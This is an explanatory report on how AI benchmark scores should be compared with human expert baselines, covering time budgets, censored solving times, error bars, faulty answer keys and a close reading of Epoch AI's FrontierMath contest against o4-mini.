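# Comparing AI Benchmark Scores with Human Experts Who Are Given Ample Time

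## What it means to call a model superhuman or within the human range

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to measure what their models can do, and they often compare the result with a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. When the model scores higher, reports tend to call it superhuman.

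One of those conditions is the time budget, the time a person or model may spend on a task or set of tasks, and changing it can change the verdict. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to give job applicants a test in which they rewrote a program to run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 beat the best applicant when both had two hours, but that the best solution anyone had submitted without a time limit was still well ahead of everything the model had produced, even over many hours. That result covers one model at the start of 2026. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page on a public leaderboard for the same test, lists 999 cycles for the newer Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour run, against 1,363 for Opus 4.5 at its best.

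### Whose score the model has to beat

Researchers can summarize a group's test results as a single number in at least three ways. The average score is the mean across individual people or teams. The best individual score is the highest that any one person or team reached. The pooled score is the share of problems that at least one of them solved. On the same set of problems, the average cannot exceed the best individual score, which cannot exceed the pooled score, so a model can score above the average but below the other two.

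Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a 2025 contest in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The average team solved 19% of the problems, the best team solved 26%, and all the teams combined solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, also from 2025, solved 22%, which was better than the average team but worse than the best one.

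Pooled scores need careful interpretation because they rise with the number of people tested. If each of *n* teams had an independent chance *p* of solving each problem, the expected pooled score would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For eight teams with a 19% chance each, this is about 81%. The real teams reached only 35% because they mostly solved the same problems.

A similar question arises for models because their answers vary between attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts, so pass@1 is its score with a single attempt. Best-of-k is the highest score among *k* attempts, and it suits tasks scored by degree, such as making a program run faster. Both measures require a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A benchmark's scorer can do this, but a user without an answer key often cannot. Epoch AI likens the pooled score of its eight human teams to a pass@8,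 which the contest compared with the model's pass@1.

The word "superhuman" has been used for most of these comparisons. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that IBM's machines faced the best players available, Garry Kasparov in chess and Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Researchers in language processing mostly compared their models with hired annotators. In SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, the human baseline of 80% on one word-meaning task is the average of annotators' scores. On most of the other tasks, the baseline is the score of a majority vote, often among five crowdworkers. A majority vote can score higher than every individual voter if the voters make their mistakes on different questions.

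*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the looser sense in a statistical method. It estimates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The model counts as superhuman if its lower bound is above the average annotator's upper bound, but it may still do worse than many of the annotators.

From here on, this report uses "superhuman" in the stricter sense, which is more useful. A model is superhuman if it scores above the best individual score in a named group at a stated time budget. It is within the human range if its score falls within the span from the group's lowest score to its highest, also at a stated time budget. Authors who prefer another statistic can at least explain why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for a brief justification whenever the human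 figure is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. It also calls for an estimate of the human figure's statistical uncertainty.

### Levels of AGI: a rank among people

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), mainly at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI that grades performance by rank. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th (an earlier version called this level "Virtuoso"). A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

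A second axis, generality, separates systems built for one task from systems that handle a wide range of them. Among narrow systems, the chess computer Deep Blue is Exceptional and the later chess program Stockfish is Superhuman. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing English means adults who are fluent and literate in English.

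A rank is more informative than a comparison with the average, but Morris and colleagues do not specify how much time people get. An essayist who ranks at the 90th percentile in a half-hour exam may not rank there when everyone has a week. They also leave open whether people may use tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern assistance systems than with one who has none. They do not supply a benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of AGI definitions, credits the scale with making generality explicit but finds that how percentiles translate into levels needs to be specified further.

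The top level is also hard to establish in practice, because nobody can test all humans. Suppose a researcher draws *n* people at random from some population and a model exactly matches the best of them. On average, 1/(*n* + 1) of the population would still score higher than the model. That is 11% if eight people are tested, and getting it down to 1% takes 99 people. A claim that a model beat the best expert is therefore weaker when fewer people were tested, which is why the claim needs to name the group.

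*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a test that is easier to carry out. The researchers would give people and the system the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and then compute the percentage of people the system outscores. In their highest example profile, a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten mental faculties they list. They note that requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

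They also changed the comparison group from adults skilled at the task, which the 2023 scale used, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This may matter little for general reasoning, but it matters a great deal for specialist subjects, since a person could be at the 99th percentile of educated adults in organic chemistry and still be a mediocre chemist.

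### t-AGI: experts with a time limit

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects and answering trivia, a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and making most diagnoses, and a one-day AGI at reviewing a scientific paper. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at large software projects and new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks one year covers nearly all tasks, because people can almost always split a longer project into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole.

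Ngo insists on comparing AI with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that "better than most humans at chess" means very little. The bar is *most* experts, which is lower than superhuman in the strict sense. For stronger claims, he defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. He also expects a system that has just become a 100t-AGI to be far better than any human at tasks that take time *t*, so the first 100-hour AGI would be superhuman at one-hour tasks.

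In the discussion under his post, Ngo says the definition compares what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a bounded amount. He leaves the model's computation aside because he thinks the hard part is usually being able to do a task at all, and that a system that can do it will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. This is an empirical guess, and it is wrong wherever a model gets a good result only through thousands of attempts that each use a lot of computation.

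One commenter objected that *t* leaves out the time an expert has already spent learning. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of intuitions he had built up over years, so a model that loses to him is being compared with years of work. Ngo replied that a month of original research is itself a one-month task, and that quizzing a model on the private findings of one expert's project is an unfair choice of questions. Both have a point, and they disagree about whether *t* should include learning. The objection matters for benchmarks because a specialist given thirty minutes draws on a career of preparation that a specialist in a neighbouring field lacks. Another commenter doubted that one year is enough to cover everything, since people need longer than that to become surgeons.

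In Ngo's definition, *t* is how long the experts may work. This differs from a time horizon, a measure that has become common for AI agents, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate fails half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, so it may not outperform anyone who has two hours to work.

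### Scores at different time budgets

Ngo's definition applies to one value of *t* at a time. A score-time curve plots the score reached against the time allowed, so it covers every value of *t*. Human curves usually start low because people spend the first part of any hard task working out what it is. The crossover time is the time budget at which the human curve overtakes the model's.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a benchmark whatever its time budget. The average expert scores 25% after 30 minutes, 45% after 4 hours and 70% after 40 hours.

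| Time budget | Average expert | Model | "The model beats the average expert" | "The model is superhuman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | 60% | True | True only if no expert reaches 60% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 60% | True | True only if no expert reaches 60% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 60% | False | False |

At the two shorter time budgets, the average expert scores below the model, so the weakest expert must too. The model is either within the human range or above it, but we can't tell which from the average. At 40 hours, the best expert must score at least 70%, so the model cannot be superhuman, and it is within the human range only if some expert scores 60% or less. The model therefore doesn't beat the average expert at every time budget, but a study that stopped after four hours would not have shown this.

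A claim that the model outperforms the experts as a group could fail earlier. If experts average 45% after four hours but have solved 65% of the problems between them, a model that scores 60% would beat their average by 15 points and still trail their pooled score by 5.

The three measured points show only that the crossover time in this example lies between 4 and 40 hours. A straight line between the last two points puts it at about 26 hours. If the experts gain equally with each doubling of time, a common pattern when progress keeps slowing, it falls at about 16 hours.

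Real models seldom have a flat curve. Many improve with more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, often counted in tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). Performance also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues compare providing a harness to giving a person a calculator. A crossover time therefore applies only to a particular model, harness and group of people, and a better harness can make it later or remove it.

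### Reasons for choosing a time budget

The right budget depends on what the comparison is for. Giving the model and the expert equal clock time makes sense when speed matters. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a self-driving car has to detect a hazard quickly as well as correctly. Even in less urgent work, a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours. If a failed server must be running again in half an hour, the model should be compared with what an expert can do in that half hour.

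Equal cost is the better rule when the question is whether an employer would gain by handing the work to a model. Suppose the experts in the invented example charge $100 an hour and a run of the model costs $50. Equal cost buys 30 minutes of an expert's time, and the model leads by 60% to 25%. Forty hours of the expert's time cost $4,000, so the employer has to decide whether scoring ten points higher than the model is worth another $3,950. It is not for a routine report, but it may well be for the design of a bridge. The employer could also spend the difference on further runs of the model, which is one reason why matching a model's budget to a person's is harder than it looks.

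A claim that a model has gone beyond human ability is a claim about what people can solve at all, so ample time is the right condition for testing it. A problem that an expert solves in the third week is within human reach, even if the expert would have failed to solve it in a two-hour test. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the teams in its own contest might have done substantially better with more time. The model took roughly 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem.

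Some time limits have no such reason. Hume cut Anthropic's test from four hours to two because the longer sessions were so hard to schedule that they delayed hiring by weeks. The shorter limit is sensible for recruitment, but it can't support a claim about the most that human engineers can do.

However, "ample" time has no clear upper limit. People given another year can learn a neighbouring field or bring in colleagues, and their scores may keep rising. Nobody can run an experiment with eight billion people working for one year, as Ngo's pairing would require. In practice, a researcher can stop when extra hours no longer raise people's scores, and should report the number of hours if the money runs out first.

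## What measurement theory requires of a human baseline

Besides the number of hours, readers of a human baseline need to know who took the test, how the researchers found them and what help they could use. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined how well existing studies meet such standards in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They drew on the literature on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which deals with how to infer something like ability from test results, to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines.

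They concluded that the methods in use are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. Claims of superhuman performance could still be true. A model may well have outperformed every expert in a poorly described study, but readers can't tell how good those experts were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a separate reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, addresses the same problem as the checklist of Wei and colleagues. It recommends that developers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had during the test, and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports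 from spring 2025 with *STREAM*. All three included several of the recommended details, though inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

### Speeded tests and power tests

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, classify tests by what limits the score. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* defines a power test as one in which people have enough time to complete every task, so their scores depend on whether their answers are correct. A speed test has easy questions, but too many for most people to finish, and the score is the number completed. A speeded test is scored on correct answers, like a power test, but most people run out of time. Many real tests fall between pure power tests and pure speed tests.

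A benchmark that is supposed to show what experts can solve should be a power test. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, quoted in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of succeeding "in infinite time". Researchers don't need infinite time to measure this. According to the same paper, performance on a power test should level off once people work slowly enough.

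Most of the evidence on time limits comes from education. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, argue that medical exams should give everyone as much time as they need, which they put at about double the standard time. They cite an experiment in which two groups of senior resident doctors were given the same amount of time to diagnose written cases. The group that saw signals suggesting it was behind schedule made 37% more errors on average. A human baseline could therefore be lower merely because participants feel rushed.

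That experiment varied the pressure but not the time. The largest comparison of people with different amounts of time that Weiner and colleagues discuss is observational. It followed 449 medical students who had extra time on their admission test and 76,262 who did not. Those with extra time later passed their licensing exams at lower rates. This does not clearly count against Weiner and colleagues, because the researchers did not know who also had extra time on the licensing exams, so the difference may reflect the loss of that time. In another study, 75 residents had 30 minutes to deal with 25 simulated emergency patients, and the faster residents were more accurate. This is unsurprising with just over a minute per patient, and the study did not test whether the slower residents would have caught up if they had had longer.

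Weiner and colleagues advocate untimed exams, but it is hard to tell from their evidence how much a benchmark score would rise with extra time. Exam questions usually take minutes. A candidate who runs out of time has often not reached the last questions, and doubling the time mostly solves this. On problems that take hours, people spend the time reading, writing code and trying approaches that fail. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem in the benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. If a study allows 30 minutes for such a problem, doubling the limit will still leave the test heavily speeded. The exam research gives good reason to suspect that short limits lower experts' scores, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on long problems.

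### What a deadline hides

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that a value lies beyond some limit. If a mathematician has not solved a problem when her four hours run out, her solution time is censored, because she might have solved it ten minutes later, the following week, or never. Giving her zero points is correct for measuring what people solve in four hours, but it is a guess about whether she could solve the problem with more time.

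Censoring also makes problems seem to take less time than they do. Suppose ten experts try a problem with a four-hour limit, and four of them solve it, after 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 hours. These times average 1.5 hours, but that average leaves out the six experts who would have needed more than four hours, if they could solve the problem at all.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by recording when each solution arrives and plotting the cumulative number against time. In this invented example, two groups of experts work on 20 problems:

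| Hours worked | Problems solved by group A | Problems solved by group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

Both groups finish with 60%, and a model that solves 13 problems beats both. Group A seems to have plateaued, since it solved nothing in the last hour. Group B solved four problems in the last hour and might well have overtaken the model in another half-hour. If a report gave only the final scores, the two groups would look like equally good evidence that the model outperforms experts.

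Such a curve resembles the score-time curve, but it comes from a single session with a single deadline, and people plan around deadlines. With four hours available, group B may have spent the first hour reading all the problems. If it had been given only one hour, it would probably have gone straight to the easiest ones and solved more than one. A plateau can also be temporary. On problems that take days, an hour without a solution is weak evidence that progress has stopped, and tired people may make progress again after a night's sleep.

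When some experts give up early, it is also harder to estimate what share of experts can solve a problem within a time limit. Suppose ten experts may spend up to eight hours on one problem. Three solve it within two hours, and four give up after three hours. Of the three who continue, one solves it after six hours and the other two are still working at the deadline. Four of the ten solved the problem, but we don't know whether those who gave up would have solved it in the remaining five hours.

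Four of the ten experts solved the problem, a raw rate of 40%. That rate is correct only if none of the four who left would have succeeded. If all of them would have, the rate is 80%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, gives a figure in between by counting people only while they are still working. After two hours, 7/10 of the experts had not solved the problem. Of those who continued past three hours, 2/3 never solved it. Multiplying 7/10 by 2/3 gives an estimate of 47% unsolved, or 53% solved.

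This estimate is right only if the people who left were as likely to succeed, given more time, as those who stayed. That is plausible if they left for an unrelated reason, such as catching a train. If they left because they had run out of ideas, their chances were probably worse, and the true figure is closer to 40%. A study should therefore record why people stopped. It should also check whether a plateau in its curve appears only because most participants had left, since the curve will then flatten even if they could have solved more.

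### The uncertainty of a score on 23 problems

Even when experts have unlimited time, their scores on a small set of problems measure their ability imprecisely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If someone answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*.

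In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%. The standard error is 8.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5% to 39%. But this formula relies on an approximation that works for large numbers of questions, and 23 is not a large number. (For a model that solved none of the 23, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain to fail every other problem too.) The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples:

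(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for o4-mini's score of 5 out of 23 runs from about 10% to 42%. That range includes the average team's 19%, the best team's 26% and the pooled score of 35%. It is therefore unclear whether o4-mini would again finish between the average and best teams on a new set of similar problems. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 260 problems.

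Testing more people improves precision less when they tend to solve the same problems. The eight teams made 184 attempts in total, counting one per team per problem. If these attempts were independent, the average score of 19% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If every team solved exactly the same problems, eight teams would provide no more information than one, and the margin would be about 16 points. The actual margin is between these two figures, and probably nearer 16 because the teams' solutions overlapped so much.

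Miller calls groups of related observations clusters and shows how to adjust the standard error for them. In one reading benchmark, where many questions refer to the same passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error. He also gives an example in which question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting four answers per question from a model instead of one halves the variance of its average score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The same arithmetic applies to people if they are roughly interchangeable, so a study with many experts and few problems would often do better to add problems than experts.

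Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing people and models problem by problem

When a person and a model attempt the same problems, researchers can learn more by comparing their results on each problem than by comparing their totals. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and an expert solves 50. If the researchers treat these as two unrelated scores, the difference is 10 points with a 95% interval from about −4 to 24, so they can't rule out that the expert is just as good.

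Now suppose they look at the individual problems:

| | Expert solved it | Expert did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model solved it | 48 | 12 |
| Model did not | 2 | 38 |

The two got the same result on 86 problems. Of the other 14, the model did better on 12. The standard error of the per-problem differences gives an interval from about 3 to 17 points for the model's lead, which excludes zero. The scores haven't changed, but the uncertainty is about half as large as before.

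This works because some problems are harder than others for everybody. A set that happens to contain many hard problems lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the effect. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is

(Var(*s*_A) + Var(*s*_B) − 2Cov(*s*_A, *s*_B)) / *n*

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores on a problem. The more the two agree about which problems are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. In the table above the correlation is about 0.73, so the gain is larger.

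Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the gain in precision "free", but he is writing about pairs of models. The correlation between people and models could be lower, because a problem that needs a long calculation may be easy for a model and exhausting for a person, while the reverse may be true of a problem that needs a good diagram. Pairing would then improve precision less, but it would still show which problems only the expert solved, which is useful to know before handing the work to a model.

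Pairing also makes it easy to see when a difference could be due to chance. If a model and a person are equally good, each problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to go either way. Six such problems would all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6% of the time. Showing that one is better by the usual 5% standard therefore requires at least six problems on which they differ. The best team in the FrontierMath contest finished one problem ahead of o4-mini, which is too small a lead to meet that standard.

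To compare a model with human experts, researchers need both sides' results for each problem on the same set of problems. If each expert answers only the questions in their own field, their scores are not comparable to the model's score on the full benchmark.

### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that the scorer marks correct answers as correct. If the answer key is wrong for a share *e* of the problems, someone who solves every problem correctly scores only 1 − *e*, or 70% if 30% of the key is wrong. Anyone who scores much higher than that has probably made the same mistakes as the key's authors or seen the key.

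If the answer key is wrong on 30% of the problems, experts who solve everything will stop at 70%, and they may seem to have reached the limit of human ability. Errors in the key also make gaps look smaller. If the same 30% of errors fall at random, a model that deserves 90% and an expert who deserves 70% will score 63% and 49%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

The problem affects even benchmarks that specialists wrote and vetted. In May 2026, before a full human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the finished audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

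If all of those errors had caused the scorer to reject correct answers, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 58%. The actual limit may have been higher, since a solver can sometimes guess the intended question. Models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version, but they all scored higher. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much they could solve.

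This matters for human baselines because they are expensive to repeat. The FrontierMath contest took place before the corrections. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the corrected benchmark in June 2026. Comparing that score with the best team's 26% in the contest would mean comparing results from different problems and different answer keys. If errors were as common in the contest as in the benchmark as a whole, they affected about 10 of the contest's 23 problems.

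Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, shows how searching for hard questions can concentrate errors. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed it or, when it was multiple-choice, did worse than chance (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

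A filter that removes the questions models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 50 of them, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

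Reviewers then have to find the errors. Phan and colleagues had people with graduate degrees review each question one to three times, then held a second round for final approval. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The article describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, which found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions or showed them to be misleading.

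Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, often because the question left out an assumption or needed a rarer kind of specialist. The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of wrong answer keys, since some changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which does not affect scores.

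One of the faulty questions concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model would accept the proposals if both models were the same. The original answer key had less than 100%, on the grounds that small rounding differences arise on real hardware. The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. Under the original key, an expert who reasoned correctly from the theory would have lost the point.

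On the questions where the auditors had changed the problem or the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. On the full exam it rose from 33% to 43%, and most of the other models gained between 7 and 10 points. Some of this gain may come from the way the auditors worked. They ran several leading models eight times on each question and used the answers as evidence of which questions were faulty. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to notice an error when the models disagreed with the key. When the models gave the same wrong answer as the key, the experts could more easily miss the error. If they did, an expert who answered the question correctly would still be marked wrong.

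## The FrontierMath competition and its several human baselines

Epoch AI held its FrontierMath contest at MIT to find out how well people do on the benchmark. Its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, lists the contest for 30 March 2025, from 12:30 to 5 pm. About forty people, in eight teams of four or five, tried to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code on their laptops, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Epoch AI also ran o4-mini on the same problems at medium reasoning effort. The contest has produced at least five figures for human performance, ranging from 19% to 52%.

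### The participants and the problems

Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. Epoch AI counted people as experts in a subject if, for example, they had a graduate degree or were working towards a PhD in it, and named it as their preferred area. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts. Most participants came from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis. The teams were therefore not made up of established researchers each working on problems from their own specialty.

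A random selection from FrontierMath would have tested the participants' knowledge as much as their reasoning, because the benchmark covers most branches of modern mathematics and nobody knows them all. Epoch AI was more interested in reasoning. It therefore chose problems that needed less background or that suited the people taking part. Seven "general" problems were within reach of a strong undergraduate. Sixteen "advanced" ones came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. (There was an eighth general problem, but Epoch AI removed it because its author was competing.)

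This choice favoured the humans, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It adds that models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if knowledge counts as well as reasoning. This is a looser use of "superhuman", since no group of people had taken the full benchmark.

General problems were worth one point and advanced problems two, and a team got an extra point for each of the five areas in which it solved anything. The first correct answer in a new advanced field thus earned three points, as much as three more general problems. The top three prizes were $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150. (The prizes probably went to each member of a team, since otherwise they would total far less than the $10,000 that Epoch AI had advertised.) The human baseline, however, is the unweighted share of problems solved. A team that spent its last hour on one topology problem instead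 of two general ones may have improved its chance of a prize while lowering the percentage that Epoch AI later reported.

### Where the model finished

| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

By these figures, o4-mini scored within the range of this human group at 4.5 hours. Epoch AI considers it roughly on par with the average team, which is reasonable because a score from 23 problems has a wide confidence interval. Epoch AI also concluded that AI was not yet "unambiguously superhuman" on FrontierMath, because o4-mini scored below the pooled human score.

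Each of the five problems that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one human team within an afternoon. In preliminary runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

Differences in knowledge don't seem to explain the result. Eight of the problems needed an undergraduate background or less. o4-mini solved around half of these, about the same as the average team, while the teams together solved 75%. Eight problems are too few to establish much, but the ranking was similar to the one on the whole set.

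### Minutes for problems that take hours

A team that divided its 270 minutes evenly had under 12 minutes per problem, or 47 person-minutes for a team of four and 59 for a team of five. o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so the teams and the model had roughly similar amounts of clock time.

However, the teams had to divide a fixed amount of time among the problems, while the model did not. If o4-mini had worked through all 23 problems one after another, it would have needed between two and nearly eight hours.

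Both budgets are small compared with the time the benchmark's creators expect people to need, which is several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. If a typical problem took the right specialist three hours, a team's 18 to 22.5 person-hours would cover six or seven problems, for a score of 26% to 30%, even if its members never duplicated any work. The best team solved six. Three hours is only an assumption, and the problems that teams solved were presumably among the quicker ones, but the calculation shows how much the time limit alone could have lowered the scores.

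The forty participants worked for about 180 hours in total, or nearly eight person-hours per problem, which is about as much work as the benchmark's creators expect a typical problem to take. But the contest divided those hours among eight teams, each of which had to read the problem and look for an approach from scratch. Eight people who each work on a problem for an hour may all get stuck at the same early step, while one person with eight hours has time to get past it. Epoch AI needed separate teams to measure how much scores vary, but with a fixed number of participants, having more teams meant each team had fewer person-hours per problem.

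Scientific American described a meeting at which mathematicians tried to find questions that o4-mini could not answer. According to the article, the model took minutes to do what would take a human expert weeks or months. The contest results don't support so large a difference in speed, since human teams needed at most four and a half hours to solve the five problems that the model solved. However, the meeting used different questions, and a contest that lasts one afternoon can't measure solving times of weeks.

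### Eight attempts against one

Epoch AI estimates human performance on these problems at 20% to 30%. It thinks the average of 19% is probably a little too low and the pooled 35% too high.

The average is low partly because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. A team without a topologist could do little on the topology problems, however good its number theorist was. Language models are trained on text from all four fields, so they don't have this disadvantage. Some of the gap between o4-mini and the average team may reflect how Epoch AI assigned people to teams. Pooling the teams' results removes this disadvantage, because a topology problem counts as solved if the team with the best topologist solved it.

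But pooling also gives people eight attempts, while o4-mini had one. These attempts overlapped heavily. If the eight teams had been independent, their pooled score would have been about 81%, according to the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the average team score and *n* is the number of teams. Their actual pooled score of 35% is what the formula gives for about two independent teams.

The published scores also show that all the correct answers were to the same eight problems. The average score of 19% amounts to 35 correct answers across the teams, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight. Nobody solved any of the other 15. The table compares independent teams with teams that have a 55% chance of solving each of those eight problems and no chance on the rest, which gives the same average score.

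| Number of teams pooled | Independent teams, equally hard problems | Eight problems within reach, 15 out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 34% | 28% |
| 4 | 57% | 33% |
| 8 | 81% | 35% |

The last column ends at 35% by construction, but it shows that most of the benefit of pooling would have come from the first four teams. If this is roughly what happened, another eight teams of the same kind would have added very little in the same 4.5 hours. The pooled score would then be a fair estimate of what this community could solve in an afternoon, and less inflated than the phrase "eight attempts" suggests. We can infer little from it about the 15 unsolved problems, since some may have needed a different specialist and others more time.

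### Adjusting for difficulty

Epoch AI also wanted to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of problems. FrontierMath's main set has three tiers, roughly at undergraduate, graduate and research level. Epoch AI calculated the share of problems solved in each tier and weighted these shares by the composition of the full benchmark:

reweighted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 score + 0.4 × Tier 2 score + 0.4 × Tier 3 score

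This raises the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI's suggested human baseline of 30% to 50% for FrontierMath comes from the two resulting figures.

Epoch AI then checked the method on o4-mini, whose score on the full benchmark it already knew. The method predicted about 37%, but the actual score was 19%. Epoch AI suggests that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than others in the same tiers, which is plausible because it chose them to be accessible to undergraduates.

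The weights themselves cause another difficulty:

| | Problems in the contest | Share of the contest | Share of the full benchmark | Value of one problem after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| Tier 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Tier 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

Three problems determine 40% of the result. If Epoch AI used exactly these weights, o4-mini's five solutions give 37% only if one was in Tier 1, two were in Tier 2 and two were in Tier 3. The two Tier 2 problems account for almost 27 of the 37 points. If the model had missed one of them, its reweighted score would have been 23%, fairly close to the true 19%.

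The prediction could therefore have failed by chance. If the problems in each tier were a random sample, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points for the reweighted score, compared with about 9 for the raw score. The prediction was 18 points too high, or about one and a half standard errors. The human figures depend on the same three Tier 2 problems, so they are no more reliable than the prediction, whether it failed because of easy problems or bad luck.

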